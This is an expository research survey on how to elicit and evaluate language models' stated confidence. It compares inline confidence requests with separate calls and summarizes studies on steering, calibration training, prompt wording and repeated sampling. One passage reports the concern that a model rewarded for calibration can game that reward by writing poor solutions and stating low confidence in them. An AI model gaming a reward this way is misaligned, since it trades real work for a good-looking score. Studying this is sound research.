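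Other text in the prompt can change a model's stated confidence even when it has nothing to do with the question. Zhang and colleagues put short remarks before the prompts of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some remarks were critical ("Your last answer was full of mistakes"), some approving ("You are a genius") and some irrelevant, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster. Average stated confidence rose from 8.43 out of 10 to 8.61 with critical remarks, 8.81 with approving ones and 8.65 with irrelevant ones. The remarks also weakened its correlation with token confidence, from 0.27 to between 0.13 and 0.18. Even criticism raised stated confidence, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on what the remark means. Telling the models to report their internal probabilities didn't significantly change either measure.

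An inline request therefore mixes two effects, because its wording can change the confidence number directly or by changing the answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) isolates the direct effect by keeping the answers fixed. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 first gave an answer and a confidence in one response to each of 100 TriviaQA questions. For the 99 questions kept after a check of the grading, the models rated the same answers again under two other wordings with the same meaning. Any change in the number must come from the new request or from randomness in sampling. However, the models wrote the original answers in response to an inline request, so this design cannot show whether that request had already affected the answers.

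### Confidence and correctness inside the model

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for interference in the model's internal state. They used three kinds of prompt:

- an answer-only prompt, which asks the model to solve a problem and doesn't mention confidence;
- a confidence-only prompt, which asks how likely the model is to solve the problem and tells it not to try;
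- a joint prompt, which asks the model to rate its confidence first and then solve the problem.

At every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called activations. Miao and Ungar averaged the activations for questions where the model stated high confidence and subtracted the average for questions where it stated low confidence. This gave them a direction in activation space associated with high stated confidence. They found a direction for accuracy in the same way, using questions the model usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from 1 if they are the same, through 0 if they are at right angles, to −1 if they are opposite.

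In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between the two directions reached +0.26 under the confidence-only prompt. Under the joint prompt it was negative in every layer and reached −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect". They suggest that activations connected with effort raise the stated confidence, so the model sounds more sure on hard problems. On this account, solving a problem and judging the chance of success are separate tasks that interfere when a model does both at once.

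The measurement doesn't quite fit the name, because Miao and Ungar took the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning that could cause contamination. The confidence-only prompt also ends with "Confidence:", so the model writes the number next, while the joint prompt ends with instructions for formatting the answer. Part of the contrast may come from what the model is about to write. The two extreme values also come from different layers, 21 and 15, although the sign under the joint prompt is negative throughout.

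Even a strongly negative similarity doesn't show that the model solves fewer problems. More direct evidence comes from steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes. Under the confidence-only prompt, steering along the confidence direction moved Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. Under the joint prompt, accuracy fell more the harder Miao and Ungar pushed the stated confidence, but they give no figures for the fall. Steering is a much stronger intervention than a request in the prompt, and adding a large vector to the activations throughout a solution could lower accuracy whatever the vector's direction. Steering by the same amount in a random direction would test this.

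Miao and Ungar's method keeps the two tasks in separate runs. One run produces 50 solutions to each question, and the share that is correct is the model's accuracy on that question. The other produces 50 confidence ratings without any solution, steered towards the accuracy predicted from the model's activations. ECE on MATH fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. Separating the tasks can therefore work well, but these gains come from steering as well as separation. The model also rates its chance of solving a question before any answer exists, which is a different task from judging a finished answer. The experiments used only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

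### When a model trains on confidence

A separate request for confidence cannot change an answer the model has already written, but training the model on such requests can change the answers it writes later. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on questions from GSM8K. They sampled ten solutions to each question and used the percentage that were correct as the question's confidence label. Each training example contained a solution followed by the question "How confident are you in your previous answer?" The training rewarded the model only for writing the correct confidence label, so it did not directly train the wording of the solution.

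Training still changed the solutions, and the LLaMA model's average response on the GSM8K test set grew from 227 to 289 tokens. About 20% of its responses included some checking of its own work, up from less than 1.5% before training. Responses with the lowest stated confidence were almost five times as long as the untrained model's average, while those with high confidence tended to be short. In a control run with random confidence labels, about four fifths of the extra length disappeared, so most of it depended on the labels being informative.

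Accuracy rose as well. The gain on GSM8K, from 68.7% to 71.3%, could be chance on a test of about 1,300 questions. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems not used in training, the LLaMA model rose from 41.2% to 56.6%, a gain too large to be chance. The Qwen model gained only 1.4 points on the same set. The checking may explain the improvement, but a model that writes more can also do better because it takes more steps.

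Jang and colleagues also trained a version that received the confidence request before it began to reason. Its prompt asks for reasoning, answer and confidence in that order, which makes it an inline request. This version was less accurate on GSM8K than the original model, and accuracy fell much further without a penalty that kept its solutions close to the original model's. When the request came after the answer, accuracy held steady or improved, even without the penalty. This is the clearest sign that an early request can hurt reasoning, but the models were trained with these requests, so the result reflects the training as well as the prompt. The same early request might not harm an untrained model.

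An early request may be risky in training because a model rewarded for accurate confidence can earn that reward by writing a poor solution and stating low confidence in it, which is well calibrated but useless. Jang and colleagues suspect something like this happened in their early-request version, whose calibration improved at the expense of its reasoning.

A similar conflict appears in reinforcement learning when one reward covers both the answer and the confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model that is overconfident but whose more confident responses are still correct more often than its less confident ones. Training can reduce the model's average confidence by making the more confident responses rarer, but this lowers accuracy because those responses are the most likely to be correct. The proof applies while the model is overconfident,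 as models usually are after RLVR.

Their remedy keeps the confidence in the same response, after the reasoning, but applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning tokens and the calibration reward only to the confidence tokens. On five sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B trained this way was as accurate as a version trained for correctness alone, and 4.3% more accurate than a version trained with RLCR, a method that adds a Brier-score penalty to the ordinary reward. The model trained with separate rewards had an ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.435 before training. Separating the rewards during training can therefore protect accuracy without a second call, though the protection isn't complete in principle because both kinds of token still depend on the same weights.

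Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ORCE*, separate the two steps as well as the rewards. Their model first writes an answer, then states a confidence for that fixed pair of question and answer. Training rewards the model for ranking the pairs by how likely the answers are to be correct, which is estimated from repeated samples. Li and colleagues report better calibration and better detection of wrong answers, with accuracy "largely" preserved. That qualification is reasonable because the same model performs both steps, so training it to state confidence can also change its answers.

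Training a model to express confidence doesn't always reduce its accuracy. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after calibration training, Llama-3-8B's answers were as good as before or slightly better. Before training, the model expressed high confidence in many wrong answers, just as it did in correct ones. The training mainly changed the late step in which the model turns its internal state into a stated confidence. A second method, which taught the model to write a special marker whenever it became uncertain during its reasoning, changed its internal processing more deeply. This fits the argument from conditioning, since a marker in the middle of a trace can influence everything the model writes after it, while a number at the end can only influence later training.

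### Why a small effect matters between checkpoints

For a single model, an inline request that shifts accuracy by a point or two is rarely a problem. If users will always see a confidence beside the answer, the accuracy with the request is even the right one to measure. Comparing checkpoints is less forgiving. Suppose the request changes the accuracy of an earlier checkpoint A by $\delta_A$ and that of a later checkpoint B by $\delta_B$. The inline comparison then gives

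$$\text{measured gain} = \text{true gain} + (\delta_B - \delta_A).$$

If asking for confidence in the same response lowers both checkpoints' accuracy by two points, the difference between them stays the same. But suppose checkpoint A is 70% accurate with or without the request, while checkpoint B is 74% accurate without it and 71% accurate with it. Comparing them with the request included shows a gain of one point instead of four. If both state 80% confidence on average, the gap between confidence and accuracy appears to shrink from 10 points to 9, but it would have shrunk to 6 if the request hadn't changed B's answers.

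$\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ probably differ. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, asking for confidence shifted the token probabilities of base models but not those of instruction-tuned ones, and an evaluator following a model through its training may well compare a base model with an instruction-tuned one. Training can also change how long a model reasons, which changes how much text the request can affect. If training included confidence requests, as it did for Jang and colleagues' models, a later checkpoint may have learned to check its work when it receives one.

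An evaluator can test for this by running both checkpoints with and without the request and comparing the four accuracies. Detecting a small effect takes a lot of data. With 1,000 questions, accuracies near 70% and independent runs, the difference $\delta_B - \delta_A$ has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so a real difference of three or four points could easily go unnoticed. Using the same questions in every run reduces the standard error somewhat.

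Grading adds another difficulty, because an answer may match the reference differently in a structured response with a confidence field than in plain text. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, correcting exact-match errors by hand and dropping one disputed question raised accuracy from 0.86 to 0.909 for DeepSeek Flash and from 0.88 to 0.919 for Claude Sonnet 5. Errors of that size could hide the effect of asking for confidence, or produce a false effect if they are more common in one format. With a separate elicitation call, $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are both zero, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate them.

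## How is a separate elicitation call made?

Asking for the confidence in a separate call takes six steps:

1. Send the question with the prompt the model would normally receive, and don't mention confidence.
2. Save the full response, including the reasoning trace if the provider returns it, with the model version and sampling settings.
3. Extract the final answer with a fixed rule and grade it.
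4. Build a new request that contains the question and the extracted answer.
5. Ask only for the probability that this answer is correct.
6. Read the number from the reply and store it with the raw reply, the answer and the correctness label.

For the question about the third president, the second request could read:

> Below are a question and the answer you gave to it earlier.
>
> Question: Who was the third president of the United States?
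>
> Your answer: Thomas Jefferson
>
> How likely is this answer to be correct? Do not change the answer, and do not explain. Reply with one line in the form below, where N is a whole number from 0 to 100.
>
> Probability: N

Under Kim and Kang's alignment rule, this request should show the same answer text that the grader saw. If the grader checks only "Thomas Jefferson" but the second request shows a paragraph that also gives his dates in office, the model may lower its confidence because of a date that the grader didn't check. For multiple-choice questions, the request must also include the options, since the model can't judge a bare "B". *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives a complete request with the question, the four options, the model's previous answer and ten labelled levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

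Because the answers are saved, an evaluator can later try another wording or scale for the confidence question on the same answers, as long as the model checkpoint is still available. The saved answers can also serve other purposes. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) collected confidence in a separate call, then asked the models whether to commit to each answer or withhold it.

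### Confidence before and after reasoning

The request above asks about a finished answer. An evaluator can also show the model only the question and ask whether it expects to solve it, as Miao and Ungar did with their confidence-only prompt. With $x$ for the question, $r$ for the reasoning trace, $a$ for the answer and $Y$ for the correctness label, the two requests ask for different probabilities:

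$$P(Y=1 \mid x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(Y=1 \mid x, r, a).$$

The probability of a correct answer before reasoning is the average of the probabilities after reasoning, over all the responses the model might write. Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts. Two thirds of the attempts look sound and are right 80% of the time, while the rest look doubtful and are right 20% of the time. The correct confidence is then 60% before reasoning and either 80% or 20% afterwards, depending on whether the attempt looks sound or doubtful.

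In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to give a first confidence, a reasoning trace, an answer and a second confidence, in that order. The model writes 32 responses to each training problem. The target for the first confidence is the share of the 32 that are correct, and the target for the second is the correctness label of that response. If 24 are correct, the first target is 0.75 for all 32 responses, while the second is 1 for the 24 correct ones and 0 for the other eight.

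Write $b_i$ for the first confidence in response $i$, $c_i$ for the second, $\hat p(x)$ for the share correct and $F_i$ for a format score, which is 1 if the response has the required parts. The reward is

$$R_i = Y_i + F_i + \left[1-(b_i-\hat p(x))^2\right] + \left[1-(c_i-Y_i)^2\right].$$

The training method uses differences in reward among the 32 responses. These responses all share the same first target, so if the model writes similar first confidences, the reward for the first confidence hardly varies and differences in the other parts of the reward outweigh it. Finlay and colleagues therefore began by training only the first confidence and the format, for 400 of the 500 steps with the smaller model and 100 with the larger one.

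On 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, the smaller model's second confidence had an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best method that trained a single confidence and 0.211 for plain RLVR. AUROC was 0.806, compared with 0.502 for plain RLVR, and accuracy was about a point lower. For the larger model, CALIBER's ECE was 0.022, almost the same as the best competing method's 0.023. But that method gave nearly every answer the same confidence, and its AUROC was 0.508, compared with 0.797 for CALIBER. Finlay and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint using the same 1,000 problems, which probably makes all of these figures look slightly better than they should.

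The models also answered questions from three sets not used in training: TriviaQA, SimpleQA and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. CALIBER had the lowest calibration error (ECE) in five of the six comparisons, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, never exceeded the best rival's.

Finlay and colleagues tested whether the targets matter by swapping them, so that the first confidence was trained on the single response and the second on the group average. Swapping raised the ECE in all six comparisons on unfamiliar questions, but made little difference for the smaller model on the mathematics problems. The evidence is weaker for the larger model, because the schedule they describe for the swapped run, 400 steps and then 100, differs from the one CALIBER used for that model.

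The average confidences show what the models gained from seeing their own reasoning and answer:

| Model and questions | Correct answers, before | Correct answers, after | Wrong answers, before | Wrong answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.626 | 0.545 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.813 | 0.514 | 0.540 |
| 30B, mathematics | 0.936 | 0.868 | 0.912 | 0.646 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.899 | 0.797 | 0.885 | 0.525 |

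Before reasoning, the larger model's confidence was almost the same for questions it went on to get right and questions it went on to get wrong. On mathematics, the gap between the two grew from 0.024 before reasoning to 0.222 after it. The model's confidence before reasoning was also poorly calibrated on unfamiliar questions, averaging about 0.89 on GPQA, where it got 58% right. Confidence given after reasoning is clearly better for deciding which finished answers to check. Confidence given before reasoning is useful for other decisions, such as whether to send the question to a stronger model.

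In CALIBER, the model gives both confidence estimates in the same response, one before its reasoning and one after. To keep the first estimate from influencing the reasoning, an evaluator can use three separate conversations. One asks the model to answer the question, one shows only the question and asks for the chance of solving it, and one shows the question and the finished answer and asks for the chance that the answer is correct.

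### What the second request shows

The second request can include the reasoning trace or leave it out. Without the trace, the model estimates $P(Y=1 \mid x, a)$, which takes account of the answer but not of how the model reached it. This probability is therefore between the two above in how much information it conditions on.

The reasoning trace can contain evidence that the answer lacks. In one of Finlay and colleagues' examples, the problem is to find how many people each person with flu infects per round if 196 people have it after two rounds. The model set up the wrong equation, got about 13.5, found that no whole number fitted, and answered 14 anyway, when the correct answer is 13. Its confidence fell from 0.80 before reasoning to 0.30 afterwards. A second call that showed only "14" would leave out the failed whole-number check, so the model would have to find the error without it.

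The trace can also mislead the model, because a long, fluent argument may make a wrong answer look well supported. Many traces also contain remarks such as "I'm pretty confident now", which the model can turn into a number. The confidence score then partly repeats what the model had already written about its certainty. Since the answers are saved, an evaluator can run the second call with and without the trace and compare the AUROC.

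The evaluator also chooses whether to continue the original conversation, as Tian and colleagues did in their two-stage prompt, or start a new one. Chat models receive a conversation as a series of messages, each marked as coming from the user or the assistant (the model). The model's answer stays in an assistant message if the conversation continues, but the evaluator usually pastes it into a user message when starting a new one.

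This change of position can have a large effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on MMLU, presenting each of the four options in turn as the answer. Stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's message. The difference was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

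Moving the answer to the user's message also lowered the average ECE by 0.179, but three quarters of the answers shown were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. With a model's real answers, the same change could make calibration worse. If a model is right 80% of the time and states 85% confidence on average, an 18-point drop in confidence turns five points of overconfidence into 13 points of underconfidence.

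The example request at the start of this section is a compromise, because it puts the answer in the user's message but tells the model that the answer is its own. Kumaran's request does the same. Evaluators should use the same form for every model in a comparison, since the size of the effect varies widely between models.

### Hidden reasoning

Some providers hide a model's reasoning trace from the user. When an evaluator continues the conversation to ask for confidence, the provider's software may keep the earlier reasoning in the model's context or drop it. For the same request, the stated confidence is therefore an estimate of $P(Y=1 \mid x, r, a)$ if the reasoning is kept and of $P(Y=1 \mid x, a)$ if it is dropped.

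The evaluator should check the current documentation for the exact model and interface to find out whether the model receives its earlier reasoning trace with the second request, and report this with the results. Token counts can give a rough indication. If the first response used 8,000 tokens of reasoning and the provider counts only 300 input tokens for the second request, the model probably didn't receive the trace.

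If the provider returns the trace as text, the evaluator can avoid the uncertainty by pasting it into a fresh conversation. Kumaran did this with four reasoning models. If the provider returns only a summary or nothing, the easiest design to reproduce is a fresh conversation that shows just the question and answer, because the evaluator knows everything in the request.

### Track records and grades

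The second request can also include material that the model didn't have when it answered. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, keep a record of a model's past tasks, with the confidence it stated, the outcome and a short lesson the model wrote after learning its grade. For a new answer, their system finds 50 similar past cases and calculates how often the model was right. It then shows the model those records, asks for a revised confidence and averages this with the past success rate. In 23 of 24 comparisons, the averaged score had an AUROC at least as good as that of agreement among ten sampled answers. This is a promising way to run a deployed system, but the score depends on the records as well as the model, so it doesn't measure what the model can judge unaided.

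The request should never include the grade of the answer being assessed. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues keep the lesson from a task hidden while the model first assesses that task, because research has found that knowing an outcome biases people's judgment even when they are told to ignore it. An evaluation program can accidentally leak the grade, for example by passing the whole stored record, including the correctness label, into the request.

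### Letting the model reason again

Most published prompts that ask for confidence in a separate call tell the model to give the number immediately. Kumaran's prompt specifies "NO REASONING OR EXPLANATION", and Xia and colleagues asked for the number with "no other words or explanation". If the model reasons first, it may solve the question again and compare the new answer with the saved one. The call then works much like sample agreement with one extra sample, and has the same weakness when the model repeats a mistake. It also takes about as much compute as generating a second answer.

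The model can give its confidence immediately or after more reasoning. Both designs are legitimate, but they measure different things. An immediate number shows how well the model can judge an answer from what is already in its context, while a number given after more reasoning also depends on how well the model can check its work. In both cases, the evaluator must grade the first answer. If the model finds an error and writes a better answer, it should report low confidence in the first one.

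An instruction in the prompt may not stop a model from reasoning in a hidden channel. To test Gemma 4 as a non-reasoning model, Kumaran turned off its thinking with a setting, whereas for Qwen 3 he relied on a prompt that asked for the option alone. The number of output tokens shows whether such an instruction worked, if the provider counts hidden reasoning. A reply of "Probability: 85" should take only a few tokens, so a count of several hundred suggests that the model reasoned first.

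### Temperature and repeated calls

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it draws each token according to its computed probabilities. Suppose a model has a 60% probability of answering 95 and a 40% probability of answering 70. At temperature 0 it always writes 95. At temperature 1 it sometimes writes 95 and sometimes 70, and the average over many calls is about 85. A single call at temperature 0 is easier to reproduce, but it doesn't show that the model also gave a much lower number a substantial probability.

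The answer call should use the model's normal temperature, and the confidence call can have its own. For the non-reasoning models, Kumaran used 0 for both calls. For the reasoning models, he used 0.8 for the answers and each provider's default for the confidence. Defaults can differ between models, so a fixed value makes the models easier to compare where the provider allows one.

*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) measured how much repeated confidence ratings vary. Each model received its own reasoning trace and answer, and rated its confidence as an integer from 0 to 100. The table gives the standard deviation of each question's ratings, averaged over questions and converted to a 0–1 scale. MedQA contains medical licensing questions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

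| Questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.064 | 0.055 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.074 | 0.127 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.011 | 0.021 |

The spread ranges from about 1 to 13 points, and both models varied most on GPQA, where they were also least accurate. These figures may overstate the randomness of the confidence call itself. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues sampled several reasoning traces per question and don't say clearly whether the repeated ratings all refer to the same trace. If each rating refers to a different trace, part of the spread reflects real differences between the traces.

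Averaging several calls reduces the random part. If the ratings of a fixed answer vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $M$ ratings has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, and the expected Brier score is

$$\text{Brier}_M = \text{Brier}_\infty + \frac{\sigma^2}{M},$$

where $\text{Brier}_\infty$ is the score with no random variation. With a spread of 0.127 on every question, a single call adds 0.016 to the Brier score and an average of four calls adds 0.004. With a spread of 0.011, the penalty is only about 0.0001 to begin with, so repeating the call achieves almost nothing. Averaging can also help AUROC by breaking ties. An answer that always gets 95 then ranks above one that gets 95 three times and 80 once.

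Whether extra calls are worthwhile depends on how the confidence numbers are used. If a system acts on each number, an error of 13 points can change its decision. If the evaluator only wants a model's average confidence over 1,000 questions, the same spread contributes a standard error of only 0.4 points, and it would usually be better to add questions than to make more calls per question.

Repeating one request can't correct a bias that comes from its wording. Using several wordings can reduce the dependence on any one of them, though their average may still be biased. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two wordings of an inline request on 100 questions with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the resulting confidence numbers. These correlations suggest that the two wordings rank answers similarly, but they would be just as high if one wording always produced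 numbers ten points above the other.

### The costs of a second call

When the second request includes the trace, the model has to read all of it again, but reading costs less than writing. At the May 2026 prices that Boubnovski Martell and colleagues list for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 10,000-token trace costs 12 cents to write and 2 cents to read. One confidence call therefore adds about a sixth to the cost, and averaging six calls doubles it, unless the provider discounts text it has already processed. A request with only the question and a short answer costs very little.

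Pasting the answer into a fresh conversation also changes what the confidence score means. A language model's activations at each token depend only on the text up to that point. If the second request continues exactly the same text, including the reasoning trace, the model can use the same activations it had while writing the answer. In a fresh conversation, the preceding text is different, so the activations are too. The score is then a new judgement of the answer, which the model could make just as well about an answer someone else wrote.

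Even when a model is asked for its confidence in the same conversation, its reply may not directly report the state that produced the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes experiments that altered a model's activations at particular tokens. Changes at the token just before the answer, whose activations directly determine the answer's first token, had no detectable effect on stated confidence, while changes just after the answer had a substantial effect. This suggests that the model assesses how well the answer fits the question once the answer is written, rather than reporting how certain it was when choosing it. The null result covers only one position, so information from elsewhere in a long trace could still affect the stated confidence.

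For someone deciding which answers to check, a new judgement made in a second call is as useful as a report of the model's confidence when it answered, provided it separates right answers from wrong ones. The difference matters to a researcher who wants to claim that the model knew it was guessing when it answered. A low confidence score from a second call can't establish this, because the model may have detected the weakness only when it processed the answer in that call.

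## Do separate and inline reports give different numbers?

Tian and colleagues' two-stage prompt did worse than their one-stage prompt when it asked for a single guess, but they tried it on only one model, in 2023. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, using three open models that write long reasoning traces: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. The full study covers 17 tasks: three in mathematics, eight in science and engineering (STEM) and six in the humanities (including law and business). The paper lists nine of these tasks, three from each domain, for its comparison of confidence requests.

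Three of the requests were inline. The plain request asked for an answer and a confidence, the verification request told the model to check its reasoning first, and the epistemic request told it to reflect on its certainty as it reasoned. The other three used a second pass, or "judge", which read the full reasoning trace and gave a confidence. The plain judge got no further guidance, the verification judge checked whether the steps were valid and consistent, and the marker judge looked for hedges and expressions of certainty. The table gives the AUROC of each.

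| Request | Mathematics | STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline, plain | 0.732 | 0.772 | 0.700 |
| Inline, verification | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.706 |
| Inline, epistemic | 0.694 | 0.761 | 0.714 |
| Judge, plain | 0.704 | 0.762 | 0.718 |
| Judge, verification | 0.738 | 0.764 | 0.715 |
| Judge, markers | 0.676 | 0.720 | 0.680 |

The best inline request and the best judge are within 0.008 of each other in every domain, and neither is better in all three. The judge's instructions on what to look for mattered more. In mathematics, the verification judge beat the marker judge by 0.062, although both read the same traces.

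Differences of 0.008 are too small to interpret here. Del and colleagues give no intervals for this comparison, but another of their tables has results for the epistemic inline prompt with the same models and tasks. There, the prompt averages 0.713 for mathematics and 0.730 for the three STEM tasks, compared with 0.694 and 0.761 above. The mathematics average is especially unstable because a third of it is based on 60 problems from AIME, a competition for school students.

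They chose AUROC because models often use the confidence scale badly while still ranking their answers well. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so the table can't show whether separate reports are higher or lower than inline ones, or closer to the model's accuracy. It also can't show whether asking for confidence inline changed the answers.

### A second answer instead of a second request

Del and colleagues found a much larger gain from sampling a second answer. They combined the average stated confidence $V$ of the responses that gave the chosen answer with the share $A$ of responses that gave it:

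$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}A + \tfrac{1}{2}V.$$

If two responses agree and have stated confidences of 90% and 80%, then $A$ is 1, $V$ is 0.85 and the combined score is 0.925. If they disagree, the method picks one at random, and the score is 0.70 if it picks the one with 90% confidence.

| Score | Mathematics | STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one response | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
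| Stated confidence, eight responses | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, eight responses | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined, two responses | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

These figures cover all 17 tasks. Two responses with the combined score beat eight responses with either score alone. Compared with a single epistemic inline report, the combination added 0.129 in mathematics and 0.064 in each of the other domains. The best judge added 0.044 in mathematics and less than 0.005 elsewhere.

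With two responses, agreement takes only two values, so agreement alone leaves most answers tied. Stated confidence breaks those ties, and disagreement helps identify some errors that the model stated with high confidence. Agreement and stated confidence were also only weakly correlated when there were few responses, especially in mathematics, so each added information the other lacked.

Del and colleagues conclude that judges improve results too little for the compute they use with reasoning models, but that depends on how the judge works. Their judge could write up to 60,000 tokens before giving a number, which can take as much compute as a new answer. A second call that gives the number immediately takes far less. An evaluator could also sample two answers and ask about each in a separate call, so the gain from a second answer doesn't favor inline requests. Del and colleagues tested the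 combination of two answers and confidence reports only with inline reports.

A combined score doesn't measure stated confidence alone. If it improves from one checkpoint to the next, the later model may state better confidences, or its answers may only have become more consistent when it is right. An evaluator who wants to study stated confidence should also report it separately.

### What an outside reader can recover

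Inline requests and judges may score similarly because most of the useful evidence is in the reasoning trace, which both can use. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested this on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with 270 questions from five sets. They controlled the trace's length by cutting it off at a limit, or by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop early. The model then gave its answer and confidence.

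Without any reasoning, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence was 0.56, barely above chance. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, it rose to 0.80. Part of this increase could reflect better answers, since accuracy also rose from 41% to 63%. But on factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning made the model's confidence much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, raising AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy only rose from 51% to 53%.

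Podolak and Verma then gave the trace, without the final answer or the confidence, to a different model, GPT-4o-mini. This reader first listed every candidate answer that the trace mentioned. It then predicted which one DeepSeek would choose, and Podolak and Verma took the probabilities $p_i$ that it assigned to the candidates. Its uncertainty score was their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

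If the trace alternates between Cambridge and London, the entropy is 0.47 bits when the reader gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and 1 bit when it gives each 50%. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, this score predicted DeepSeek's correctness with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence.

This result is evidence about whether models have privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about their own chances of being right that an outsider reading the same text lacks. If a model needed such knowledge to judge its answers, a smaller model from another company should do clearly worse at judging them. With 270 questions, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02, so the comparison could have missed a small advantage for DeepSeek, but a large one is unlikely.

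The two scores ranked the answers somewhat differently, however. Their rank correlation was 0.57, so DeepSeek's number could depend considerably on things that the reader missed. The prompt also helped the reader by telling DeepSeek to reason about its confidence as well as its answer. The example trace that Podolak and Verma print includes the sentence "I'm pretty confident about that." A trace that doesn't mention confidence, as in the first step of a separate elicitation call, may give an outside reader less information about the model's confidence.

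Podolak and Verma go further and argue that the model has no hidden estimate of its uncertainty to report, and must explore alternatives in writing before it can give a useful number. Their data only partly support this. When they sampled ten short answers per question without reasoning, the spread of those answers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.88. The model's probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about its errors before any reasoning, even though its stated confidence reflected little of it. Miao and Ungar's success in predicting accuracy from activations supports the same conclusion.

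This suggests that a separate call that includes the trace should rank answers about as well as an inline report does, which fits Del and colleagues' results. As a control, an evaluator can send the same question, trace, answer and confidence request to a second model of similar ability. If the original model's numbers have a higher AUROC, self-knowledge may explain the difference. If they don't, the numbers are better understood as the product of a careful reading of the text.

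### The same answer, supplied again

Kim and Kang kept answers fixed more strictly. They first had five open models write a guess and a probability in one response. They then gave each model the same prompt, filled in its own guess as the start of the response, and let it write only the probability. Average confidence changed by at most 0.022 in any of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and about 97% of the individual probabilities did not change.

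Kim and Kang always took the most probable token, and the number came after almost exactly the same text in both runs, so the results were almost bound to be similar. It made little difference whether the model had just generated the guess or received it as input. But the result doesn't show that a fresh conversation, where the text before the number is different, would give the same number.

Another of their checks is closer to a separate elicitation call. The models first answered a prompt that asked for a short guess without mentioning confidence. Kim and Kang then placed each guess in a response to the confidence prompt and collected the probability. Average AUROC was 0.708, compared with 0.702 for the original inline reports. Many answers differed between the two prompts, so the averages don't cover identical answers, but the result doesn't suggest that asking later makes the reported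 confidence much better or worse. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and gave no reasoning.

Kim and Kang also supplied answers that the model had not written. These results say more about how weakly the number depends on whether the answer is right:

- The reference answer received only 0.056 more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. In 46% of pairs the two received the same number, and in 22% the wrong answer received more.
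- The correct answer to an unrelated question received 0.183 on average, so the models could reject an answer that was plainly out of place.
- On questions the model had got wrong, its own wrong answer received 0.044 more than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one.

The last result may arise because whatever led the model to give the wrong answer also leads it to judge that answer correct. This explanation doesn't require the model to favor its own work, and the prompt never identified who had written the answer. A separate call can't remove this kind of error, because the same underlying mistake affects both calls.

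Confidence also changed with the form of a correct answer. TriviaQA lists several accepted versions of each answer. When Kim and Kang supplied the main version instead of the first listed alternative, confidence rose by 0.114 on average, and by 0.152 where the two strings differed. The alternative received slightly less confidence than another model's wrong answer. An evaluation program that tidies answers before the second call, for example by expanding a surname to a full name, can therefore change the confidence without changing the correctness label. Showing the model its original answer is safer.

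The comparison between stated and token confidence depends even more on the surrounding text. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 on the main answers. Token confidence for the same answers had an AUROC of 0.568 when they followed a bare question and 0.757 when they followed the prompt that had produced them, so stated confidence looks clearly better in the first case and worse in the second. The context changed which measure scored better in eight of the 20 combinations, even after Kim and Kang allowed for sampling error.

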